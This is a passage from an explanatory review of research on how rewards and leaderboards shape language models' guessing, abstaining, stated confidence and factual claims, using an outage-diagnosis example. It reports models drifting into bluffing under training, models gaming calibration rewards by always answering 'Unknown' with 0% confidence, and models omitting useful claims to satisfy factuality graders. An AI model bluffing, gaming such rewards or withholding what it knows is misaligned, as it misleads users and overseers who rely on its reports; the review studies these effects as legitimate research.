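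A model that initially earns slightly less from honest answers than from bluffing can still recover if it gets better at the task quickly enough. The clearest demonstration used logic puzzles. The model could claim that a conclusion followed from the given facts, which earned 1 with a valid proof and b without one, or that it didn't follow, which earned r only if a program accepted the model's working. When the conclusion didn't follow, claiming that it did was a bluff that always earned b. In four training runs, honest verdicts on these puzzles initially earned an average of 95% of b. All four runs drifted towards bluffing and then recovered, ending with honest verdicts on 68% to 85% of these puzzles. Four control runs started with the same average payoff, but honest verdicts earned r at random, at the model's initial success rate, so improving brought no extra reward. All four control runs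 collapsed into bluffing.

On the same puzzles, the researchers tested whether the internal activations of a model that had learned to bluff still contained the correct answer. A simple readout of those activations, fitted before training, could still detect whether the conclusion followed. The model therefore kept at least some of its ability to work out the answer, even though training had changed what it reported.

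Developers can try to correct for excessive refusal during training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search for information and gives them a larger reward for refusing questions that the starting model usually failed. If a model refuses much more often than the starting model's success rates predict, the reward shrinks and can become a penalty. This should curb a general rise in refusals, but a model could still refuse the expected number of questions and choose the wrong ones.

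### How often leading models guess in late 2026

AA-Omniscience, a test from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, measures guessing directly. Its current version asks 3,000 factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't right, including partial answers and refusals. A model that always answers and never gives a partial answer would score 100% on this measure no matter how much it knew.

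Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Neither was among the two most accurate models in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

The test also has a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong and declined or partly answered the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54, which together with its hallucination rate implies about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but Carbon scores higher if each wrong answer loses more than about half a point.

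In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy. The firm removed questions that had become too easy in October, so these two rates aren't strictly comparable with the newer ones.

These rates include confident mistakes as well as guesses. A model with high confidence in a false date will state it under any scoring rule, and the test can't distinguish that error from a low-confidence guess. Credit for abstaining can reduce guessing but not confident mistakes.

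Leaderboards have also started to change. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a general index of nine tests that gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to a low hallucination rate. With these weights, a guess by a model with Carbon's results raises the index only if it is more than about 58% likely to be right. But a model with Fable 5.1's rounded results would slightly lower its index by correctly answering a question it would otherwise have declined, because its errors would then make up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. Subtracting a fixed number of points for each error would avoid this.

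Artificial Analysis also uses a multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam that lets models decline to answer. The original exam, one of the ten tests in Kalai and colleagues' review, gave no credit for declining.

### From leaderboards to explanations

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, algorithms and models partly by their test scores, so tests that reward guessing lead to models that guess. This is plausible, but their experiment involved no training. It showed that a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject a useful safeguard, but not that any developer has done so. The TruthRL experiments used right-or-wrong scoring as the training reward, whereas a leaderboard affects training much less directly. Google and OpenAI compete on the same leaderboards, yet Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4% and GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%. Those rates come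 from different versions of the test, but such a large gap suggests that developers have considerable freedom to train for caution.

Abstaining also reveals much less than stating a partial belief would. In the outage example, a model that can name only one cause should blame the configuration, or abstain if the threshold is 75%. Either way, mentioning the disk would not raise its score. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories are deliberately simple, and would also like tests to handle phrases such as "I would guess..."

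*Abstain-R1* (2026) goes a little further by rewarding a model for identifying what is missing when a question can't be reliably answered from the information given. After the outage, such a model might name the disk's health record as missing, which would at least tell the engineer where to look next. But the reward applies to questions that lack essential information, and a model could name the missing record without giving its estimate of how likely a disk failure is.

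Che and colleagues remove the option to refuse during training. Their model must always answer and report its confidence, and the developer decides afterwards which answers are confident enough to show. This keeps the model from learning to refuse every question and preserves the 70% estimate for the configuration, but a model that gives one answer per question still cannot also mention the disk.

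## Can a reward make stated confidence honest?

A model that must give a confidence with every answer has no reason to give an honest one unless the number affects its score. Suppose a grader adds q points when the answer is right and takes off q points when it is wrong, where q is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average score is

pq − (1 − p)q = (2p − 1)q.

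Whenever p is above 50%, the score keeps rising with q, so the model scores best by claiming 100% confidence whether it is 51% sure or 99% sure. In the outage example, it would state the 70% diagnosis as a certainty. Under a proper scoring rule, the model instead gets its best average score by reporting p itself.

### Two rules that reward honesty

Glenn Brier proposed the best-known proper scoring rule in 1950, for checking weather forecasts. The Brier score is a penalty of (1 − q)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one. The average penalty is

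p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only (q − p)² depends on what the model reports. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so an honest report gives the lowest average penalty. If a model is 70% sure but claims 95%, its average penalty rises by 0.25², or about 0.06.

The logarithmic score, which base models already minimize when they learn to predict text, gives a penalty of −ln(q) for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The slope of the average penalty with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it. The average penalty is therefore lowest at q = p, so this rule is also proper.

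The two rules differ most near 0% and 100%. A wrong answer given with 99.9% confidence loses about 1 point under the Brier score and 6.9 under the logarithmic score, whose penalty has no upper limit. If a possible cause has a 5% chance of being right and the model reports 0% instead of 5%, its expected loss rises by only 0.0025 under the Brier score but becomes infinite under the logarithmic score. So although honest reporting earns the best expected Brier score, that score gives a model very little reason to distinguish a small probability from zero.

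### Paying for the right answer as well

If the reward scores only the stated confidence, a model can avoid any penalty by giving an answer it knows is wrong. Under the Brier score, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being right receives an average penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for blaming the configuration and 0.16 for blaming the disk. If it blamed a volcano with 0% confidence, its penalty would be zero.

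Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combine the two goals in a method called RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence, and earns 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. An honest report then earns

p − p(1 − p) = p²

on average. That is 0.49 for the configuration, 0.04 for the disk and 0 for the volcano, so the model does best by naming its likeliest answer and stating its real confidence.

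The balance between the two parts matters. This table shows the average reward for an honest report under four rules, and it includes a harder case where the model's best guess is 40% likely to be right.

| Answer | Brier only | Right answer + Brier | Right answer + doubled Brier | Right answer + logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration (70%) | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Best guess in a harder case (40%) | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
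| Failing disk (20%) | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| Absurd answer (0%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a doubled Brier penalty, the model earns more by giving up whenever its best guess is less than 50% likely to be right. With the logarithmic score, the threshold is about 65%. Damani and colleagues prove that a large enough credit for right answers removes this incentive for any bounded proper scoring rule, and a credit of 1 is enough for the Brier score. No finite credit is enough for the logarithmic score.

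They also tried both rules on a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a lottery with five outcomes and could either predict the next one or give a non-answer with 0% confidence. With the logarithmic score, it learned to give the non-answer nearly every time and got nothing right. With the Brier score, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. Accuracy didn't collapse on ordinary factual questions, where it was 59.5% with the logarithmic score and 62.1% with the Brier score.

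These rewards are closely related to the thresholds that Kalai and colleagues proposed for abstaining. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove that averaging such threshold rules produces a reward for honest confidence. A grader could pick a threshold t at random, count the answer only if the stated confidence q is above t, and penalize errors by the amount that matches t. If it picks lower thresholds more often, in proportion to 1 − t, the average is exactly the RLCR reward. A model that overstates its confidence therefore answers at thresholds where it should have abstained.

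### What happened in training

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed both paragraphs from a third of the questions, one from another third and neither from the rest, so that the model often lacked the information it needed. They trained another copy on 15,000 mathematics problems. In the table, the calibration gap is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, and the unfamiliar tasks are kinds of questions the model didn't train on.

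| Training | Right | Gap | Right, unfamiliar tasks | Gap, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| HotpotQA: right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |
| Mathematics: none | 56.1% | 39 | 47.8% | 45 |
| Mathematics: right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | 26 | 52.5% | 49 |
| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 10 | 50.9% | 25 |

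On familiar questions, RLCR made stated confidence much more accurate, with almost no drop in right answers. Confidence scores also better separated right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of HotpotQA answers, one right and one wrong, the right one would have the higher confidence 69% of the time after RLCR, compared with 50%, the rate expected by chance, after right-or-wrong training.

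RLCR also asks the model to analyze its doubts before it states a confidence, but the reward seems to matter more than this step. Adding the analysis to the model with right-or-wrong training reduced its gap on HotpotQA only from 37 points to 34. The RLCR model without the analysis had a gap of only 9 points.

The average gap of 21 points on unfamiliar tasks includes both overconfidence and underconfidence. The model trained on HotpotQA got 12% of the obscure factual questions in SimpleQA right, with a gap of 34 points. It got 91% of the easy common-sense questions in CommonsenseQA right, with a gap of 30. The gap must be mostly overconfidence on SimpleQA and mostly underconfidence on CommonsenseQA, which would put its average confidence at roughly 46% and 61%, respectively. Its confidence apparently changed far less than its accuracy between the two tasks. Its confidence may have been based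 partly on its success rate in training, since it got 44% of held-out questions from the modified HotpotQA right.

So a developer can't assume that a confidence of 70% means the same thing on a new kind of task, and neither can an engineer facing a new type of outage.

### Rewards that teach a model to give up

Tan and colleagues tested whether models exploit badly balanced rewards. The table shows how often a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the right answer after training with different rewards. The first three columns of results come from a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing, and the last comes from the easiest part of DeepMath, a set of math problems.

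| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Right answer + Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Right answer + doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Right answer + logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The results largely match the arithmetic. Doubling the Brier penalty reduced the number of right answers by about a sixth on easy HotpotQA questions and by more than half on hard ones, where the model's best guess was more often below 50%. By the end of training, models under such rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. These models could score very well on a calibration test, because a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

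The arithmetic doesn't predict every result. On another mathematics dataset, BigMath, the doubled penalty barely reduced accuracy, even on hard problems the model solved only about a third of the time. Tan and colleagues leave open when models learn the trick. They also got good accuracy with the logarithmic score when they gave it about a fifth of its usual weight.

Proper rules can also differ in which mistakes they penalize more. Under the Brier score, a model that is 70% sure loses 0.04 whether it claims 90% or 50%. One alternative gives a model that states confidence q a reward of q points for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Honesty is still best, but the model now loses 0.13 by claiming 90% and 0.05 by claiming 50%. Across a range of such rewards, the models tended to become less overconfident as the rule penalized overconfidence more heavily. This gives developers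 some control over whether a model errs toward overconfidence or underconfidence, but it may reduce accuracy. With this alternative, accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems fell to 33.1%, although the rule gives a model no reason to answer wrongly.

### Scoring confidence in the reasoning

A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, and a reward based only on the answer will still encourage it to be confident. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) ask the model for its confidence that its reasoning is correct, r, as well as its confidence in its answer, q. They start with the RLCR reward and subtract a(q − r)² when the answer is right and br² when it is wrong, where the developer chooses the weights a and b. The first deduction discourages the model from being sure of an answer whose reasoning it doubts. The second penalizes confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

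They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on six unfamiliar sets of questions. Their method gave a calibration gap of 16 points, compared with 20 for RLCR and 50 for right-or-wrong training. Accuracy was similar for all three, at 47.3% with their method, 46.0% with RLCR and 47.6% with right-or-wrong training. A Llama model did less well. Its accuracy on mathematics was 56.7%, above the 52.1% with RLCR but below the 59.5% with right-or-wrong training, and all three kinds of training made it less accurate on unfamiliar tasks.

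The smaller gap didn't make the Qwen model's confidence more informative. On unfamiliar tasks, the model gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a wrong one only 54% of the time, the same as with RLCR. It had mostly learned to state lower confidence, so its stated confidence would hardly help an engineer decide which of two diagnoses to trust.

The combined reward also isn't quite a proper scoring rule. With a = b = 1, a model that is 70% sure of its answer earns the most on average, 0.405, by reporting about 58% for the answer and 41% for the reasoning. An honest report of 70% for the answer would earn it at most 0.387. Smaller weights weaken this incentive to understate confidence, though the incentive may be useful for models that start out overconfident.

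Lee and Lee found a gap of 15 points on unfamiliar tasks when they used only the deduction for wrong answers, and 21 points when they used only the deduction for right answers. Almost all the improvement therefore came from penalizing confidence in reasoning that led to wrong answers. But with that deduction alone, the model would score best by always reporting 0% for its reasoning, so the second number can help calibrate the first even if it isn't an honest report of confidence.

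### From numbers to words

Explanations usually express doubt in words, so someone has to decide what probability "probably" stands for before a scoring rule can grade it. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compared how sure an answer sounds with how consistently the model gives it. They defined decisiveness as the probability a reader would give the claim after reading only the answer. To measure the model's confidence, they asked it the same question 20 more times and calculated the share of answers that didn't contradict the first. Faithfulness is 1 minus the difference between decisiveness and confidence.

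Suppose 14 of 20 further answers agree that a bad configuration caused the outage and six contradict it, so the model's confidence is 70%. Stating the diagnosis flatly gets a faithfulness score of 0.7, while a hedge that readers take to mean 70% gets 1. The overall score gives equal weight to every level of confidence, so a model that always sounds certain averages about 0.5.

The GPT and Gemini models of the time scored 0.52 to 0.57 with an ordinary prompt, because they stated everything without hedging. Asking them to hedge when unsure raised the best score to 0.70, but most scores stayed below 0.6. The models often hedged answers they gave consistently and stated inconsistent ones as fact.

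Faithfulness is a different goal from calibration. A model that gives the same wrong cause all 20 times is perfectly faithful if it states that cause without hedging. Proper scoring rules can correct such a mistake, but only if the grader knows the right answer. Developers could measure faithfulness without knowing the right answer, even for outages that no one has explained.

Models can also be trained to express confidence that matches how consistent their answers are. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 factual questions and measured how often each answer agreed with the other nine. They added a hedge to match the level of agreement, such as "likely" for 55% to 70%, and trained the model to imitate the hedged answers. Faithfulness for a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model rose from 0.52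 to 0.78, and was nearly as high on two other sets of factual questions. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points. The largest failures were on questions where the model was very consistent but now sounded too unsure.

Their wording for low probabilities would work badly for weak considerations. Their scale uses "almost impossible" for probabilities above 10% and up to 20%. A failing disk would therefore be listed in the outage report as an "almost impossible" cause, and few engineers would check it. On the main test, the trained model labeled 54% of its own answers "impossible" or "almost impossible". The researchers also tried a milder set of phrases, with "improbable" for the same range, and faithfulness was slightly higher, at 0.80, so developers could choose less misleading words without losing the benefit.

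A model might also use hedges consistently but with its own meanings. If it always wrote "perhaps" when it was 80% sure, people could learn what it meant. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. As before, confidence is measured from repeated answers. The paper averages the model's confidence for each phrase and checks whether that average predicts the model's confidence when it uses the phrase again.

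Within one set of questions, the average error was 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. When the phrase's meaning came from a different set, the error was 12 to 29 points. Different phrases also had similar meanings. For most models, the spread between phrases was at most about a fifth of their average confidence, so "perhaps" and "probably" might convey nearly the same confidence.

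Most models ranked their phrases in a fairly consistent order across tasks, but largely because they were more confident when they didn't hedge. When the researchers excluded unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. A hedge from these models therefore indicates some doubt, but not reliably how much. None of the models had the training that Eikema and colleagues used, and that training might make the phrases more distinct. Larger models were more consistent across tasks but distinguished even less between phrases, so making models more capable may not solve the problem.

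### What one honest number leaves out

Even if the RLCR reward worked perfectly on the outage, the model would write the single-cause report, blaming the configuration with 70% confidence, because mentioning the disk still wouldn't raise its reward. Training for one answer may even suppress the alternatives. To address this concern, *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends the reward to several answers, each with its own confidence.

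The engineer knows there is a 30% chance of some other cause, but not whether one cause accounts for most of that 30% or twenty share it. Asking the model repeatedly might lead it to name the disk, but the confidence it states could be misleading. When Damani and colleagues added up their model's confidence in different answers to the same question, the total often exceeded 100% on unfamiliar tasks, although only one answer could be right.

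A confidence score also doesn't show why the model is unsure. RLCR models write an analysis of their uncertainty, but the reward doesn't depend on whether that analysis identifies the real problem. In one example, the model had to count how many different films five friends had seen. It didn't subtract some of the films that smaller groups had watched together, and answered 71 instead of 63. It gave a sensible confidence of 60%, but its analysis attributed the doubt to an ambiguous phrase in the question. A reader who followed that explanation would have reread the question and missed the counting mistake.

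## Do penalties for unsupported claims make long explanations say less?

A long explanation can contain dozens of claims, and Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that paying people to check one explanation costs about $4. Developers therefore use automatic factuality graders, which check claims with language models and a search engine. Training a model on the graders' scores can teach it to leave out claims that might fail the check. Whether it also leaves out useful facts depends on what the grader counts and what else the training rewards.

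### How a factuality grader works

A factuality grader, like other claim checkers, splits a text into short claims and judges each one. *VeriFastScore* (2025) calls this "decompose and verify".

Early graders of this kind extracted everything, including lines such as "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape". *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes a grader that extracts only claims about events or states that a reliable source could confirm, skipping advice, fiction and opinions. The grader runs a Google search for each claim, and a model reads up to ten results.

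VeriScore has only two verdicts, so "unsupported" covers both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims it doesn't settle. When people checked 320 claims against the search results, they found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 unsettled, so about 94% of the unsupported claims were unsettled. Song and colleagues investigated 15 of the unsettled claims further by hand, and they confirmed one and found weak evidence against another.

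This is a problem for weak considerations, because the evidence usually hasn't settled whether a suspicion is true. In the outage example, a web search would find nothing, so the grader would need the company's logs. The logs show that a disk had read errors, but not that the disk caused the server errors. The grader would mark "a failing disk caused the outage" as unsupported even while engineers were still investigating that possibility.

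### A reward that protects supported facts

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues use VeriScore inside a training reward:

R = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW.

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that are supported. W is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance, and the developers choose the weights λ and μ.

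Suppose an answer makes ten claims and eight are supported. The first term is 8/11, or 0.73. Deleting the two unsupported claims raises it to 8/9, or 0.89, and leaves the detail term unchanged, because F is still eight. The detail term therefore rewards an answer for keeping supported facts, but not for keeping an honest conjecture that the grader can't confirm.

The detail term can still encourage a model to include a doubtful claim, since it might pass, but the effect is small at the weights tested. If an answer has eight supported claims and no unsupported ones, adding a ninth raises the first term on average only if that claim is more than 89% likely to pass. With λ = 0.1, the largest weight in the study, the threshold falls to 80%. For a claim with a 20% chance of passing to be worth including, λ would have to be about 3.3, and the detail term would then be worth eight times as much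 as precision.

The relevance term gives little protection either. The researchers set μ to 0.1, so winning the comparison adds 0.1 points, while deleting the two unsupported claims adds 0.16. The model would gain from the deletion even if the judge then preferred the other answer.

All of this assumes that a conjecture counts as a claim. If the model writes "a failing disk may have caused the outage", the result depends on how the extractor handles "may". The table shows the first term when that sentence is added to the answer with eight supported claims and the disk turns out not to be at fault.

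| Extractor | Claim that the grader checks | First term |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the sentence | None | 0.89 |
| Removes the hedge | A failing disk caused the outage | 0.80 |
| Keeps the hedge | A failing disk may have caused the outage | 0.90 if the log counts as support |

Song and colleagues treat hypotheticals as unverifiable, so their extractor should skip some tentative sentences. A model then gets neither a penalty nor credit for raising a possibility in those sentences. If an extractor instead removes the hedge and keeps the claim, a model gains nothing by hedging a doubtful claim and must either risk the full penalty or leave the claim out.

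If the extractor instead keeps the hedge, a model could collect points by listing possibilities, because almost anything may have caused an outage. People also find hedged claims hard to check. Some disagreements among the VeriScore annotators came from claims that used "can" where the evidence used "could".

### What training changed

Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with several versions of the reward. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. GPT-4o made the comparisons in the last column.

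| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

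The researchers chose the version with precision and relevance as their main model. Its answers made fewer claims in total, 39.8 compared with 45.6, but they included five or six more supported claims and half as many unsupported ones. So a penalty for unsupported claims doesn't have to leave the reader with fewer facts.

Many of the missing claims were not worth keeping. When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the untrained model named the wrong founder and invented a figure for yearly emergency visits. The trained model left both out and added the hospital's address. But the study doesn't separate inventions like these from reasonable conjectures, so it can't show how many reasonable conjectures the trained model also left out.

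Raising λ from 0 to 0.1, with the relevance term in place, added 21.4 claims per answer. About 71% of the added claims were supported, close to the precision of the rest of the answer, so rewarding detail does not seem to have produced many wild guesses. Judges liked the longer answers less, partly because the added claims were often irrelevant.

The clearest sign of models saying less came before the reward training. To give the model a starting style, the researchers wrote two examples of careful reasoning about historical questions. The first omits when the Haymarket rally of 1886 began, reasoning "I'm not sure so it's better to leave it out", and replaces an uncertain number of deaths with "multiple casualties". The second omits the names of the people who discovered a cave, the age of some footprints, and any mention of a bison that may not be in the paintings.

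The untrained model was shown these examples and wrote ten answers to each question, and the researchers then trained it to imitate the most precise one. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Reward training then raised that number to 29.0. The examples probably contributed to the fall, although choosing the most precise of ten answers would also favour short ones.

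### A reproduction with a tenth of the training

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this result and four others. They had far less computing power, so they trained for 400 steps instead of about 3,700 and adjusted a small set of added weights rather than the whole model. The table compares the changes on two of the question sets.

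| Measure | Original study | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| Supported claims, biographies | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| Precision, Alpaca-Fact | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
| Supported claims, Alpaca-Fact | 30.7 → 36.9 | 20.0 → 18.1 |

Precision rose slightly, and supported claims fell by about a tenth. Amatya and colleagues had predicted a much smaller gain than in the original, and they say the run tests the effect of using a tenth of the budget rather than the method itself. The reward hardly changed during training, so the model had barely begun to learn from it.

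Their separate test of the imitation stage helps explain the lost facts. Imitation alone lowered supported claims from 12.0 to 10.3 per biography, while unsupported claims fell only from 15.6 to 15.2. The short period of reward training that followed changed little. In both studies, the model said less after imitating careful answers, but only the original study trained long enough for the reward to reverse this.

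FAITH, another of the five methods, trains a model on short factual questions. After training, the model's average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. These biographies had the highest precision of any method compared, 37.4%, but contained only 0.4 supported claims on average, so precision alone can be misleading. The short training answers are a more likely cause than the reward, because the biographies shrank before reward training began.

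There were also many true but off-topic claims in the reproduction. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one trained model replied that it might not have any information, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The precision term gave this answer 0.93. If the model had stopped after its first statement, it would have made no claims and scored 0. The other methods that produced long answers led to off-topic claims about as often, so this reward may not have caused them, but it did not encourage stopping.

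VeriScore also made mistakes, mostly by rejecting good claims. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted but only 65% of its rejections. When the researchers checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that wrote long answers. A model can therefore lose points for a true and relevant claim because the source used to check it lacks the evidence.

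### Penalizing only contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, avoid part of this problem with a stricter but narrower rule. Their verifier compares the whole answer with documents from the web. The answer earns 1 if the documents contradict nothing in it and 0 otherwise. The rule does not penalize a conjecture that no document addresses. Because the verifier receives full sentences, its input also includes any hedges.

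This rule gives no credit for adding a claim, so in principle it favours short answers too. The main protection is the usual training term that keeps a model close to its starting point, which seems to have been enough for the Qwen model trained with this rule. The share of false claims in its long answers fell by 39.3%, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. Its score on AlpacaEval, a general test of answer quality, dropped by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for a model trained on the VeriScore measure.

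A contradiction rule suits open questions better than settled ones. During an investigation, nothing contradicts the suspicion that the disk was at fault. But if the documents include a final incident report that contradicts it, an answer that flatly blames the disk would score zero, however good the rest of it was.

### Giving credit for coverage

A more direct way to stop a model from saying too little is to list what a good answer should contain. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) build this list from the model's own knowledge. They sample eight answers to each question from the model before reinforcement learning, check the claims against Wikipedia, and keep those that are supported and important. During training, they reward the model for the share of the list its answer covers, for being right about the items it mentions, and for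 a truthfulness score averaged over all its claims.

The researchers varied the weights on these parts while training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows results on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 1.

| Reward | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 43.5% | 66.1% |
| Truthfulness only | 72.4% | 36.9% |
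| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% |
| Half truthfulness, half checklist | 55.2% | 68.1% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone cut recall from the equivalent of about 21 supported claims to about 12. The truthfulness score is a plain average, without the extra 1 that Chen and colleagues put in the denominator, so adding a claim that is only as reliable as the others doesn't raise it. Only the reward weights changed between runs, so this is good evidence that such a reward can make explanations less informative.

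On two other sets of questions, however, recall was slightly higher after truthfulness training than before any training. It reached 63% on one set and 24% on the other, compared with 78% and 30% under the mixed reward. A model judge preferred the truthfulness-only answers to the untrained model's in just 37% of comparisons on the first set and 15% on the second.

The checklist is a promising remedy for reporting failures because it gives a model credit for reporting facts it has shown it can produce. But every item has passed a check against Wikipedia. A possibility that is 20% likely would normally fail that check, so the model would get no coverage credit for mentioning it.

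Plain coverage also treats trivial and essential facts alike. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) evaluate models by weighting facts by importance. They extract facts from sources, and a model judge rates each from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience (how central it is to the topic). They rescale both ratings to 0–1 and add them to get the fact's importance. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts an answer covers, divided by the total for all the facts.

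Suppose the reference list for the outage has three facts. The configuration change gets 5 for both ratings, the disk's read errors get 4 for both, and the time of the first error gets 2 and 1. Their weights are 2, 1.5 and 0.25. A report with the configuration change and the time covers two of the three facts, and so does a report with the configuration change and the read errors. Weighted recall is 60% for the first report and 93% for the second.

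In tests on six models, Jafari and colleagues found that models covered the few most important facts more reliably than the full list. Writing more was an inefficient way to improve recall. On LongFact, a set of questions that need long answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 50% more claims than GPT-4o-mini, but its unweighted recall was only slightly higher (44.4% against 42.6%) and its precision was 10 percentage points lower. Jafari and colleagues used the measure only for evaluation, so nobody yet knows how a model would respond to training on it.

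Importance weights help with the read errors, which are a fact in the log, but not necessarily with the suspicion that the disk caused the outage. The judge's instructions count a fact as covered only if a careful reader of the answer "would be confident that the fact is true". Suppose the disk did cause the outage. The full report gave this a 20% chance, which would have been valuable to the engineer but would not have made any reader confident of it. Under a strict reading, the report would get no credit for the disk unless the claim extractor had already removed the doubt.

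### Making doubtful claims broader

A model can also make a doubtful claim less specific instead of deleting it, as in the Haymarket example with "multiple casualties". The reward from Chen and colleagues is slightly higher for this than for deletion. In the answer with ten claims, the first term of the reward is 0.89 if the model deletes the two unsupported claims, and 10/11, or 0.91, if it restates both so that they pass.

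In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme developed a systematic way to make claims less specific so that they are more often correct. They ask a small Llama model the same question 100 times, and GPT-4o groups the answers that mean the same thing. Starting from the most common group, they add the most similar groups until the set covers a chosen share of the 100 answers. GPT-4o then writes a claim that fits everything in the set and, as far as possible, nothing outside it. They choose the share by using questions with known answers to find how broad the claims must be to keep the error rate below a target.

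For example, the model gave Kyiv as the birthplace of the singer Pepi Litman, which is wrong. A broader version of the claim gave the birthplace as a major cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine, which is also wrong. Removing "central or eastern" made it correct.

On two sets of factual questions, accuracy rose steadily as the claims became broader. On the harder set, SimpleQA, broadening the claims worked much better than declining to answer the questions with the least agreement. With broad enough claims, the small model was more accurate than GPT-4o. But the researchers had told the grader to accept any answer consistent with the right one, so it did not penalize vague ones. A separate measure of how much information the claims contained fell steadily.

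The full procedure is slow, so Jiang and colleagues also trained a model on 3,770 of the resulting examples to rewrite claims directly. The trained model raised the precision of biographies and made claims broader when instructed to increase certainty. The same model without this training didn't follow such instructions consistently.

Broadening a claim takes the less likely answers into account but hides how likely each one is. Suppose that in 100 sampled diagnoses of an outage, the cause is the configuration in 70, the disk in 20 and the network in 10. A claim that covers the first 90 might be "a fault in the servers' configuration or hardware caused the outage". This is probably true, but an engineer who reads it can't tell that the configuration is the better place to start.

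## Do models leave out alternatives they could have reported?

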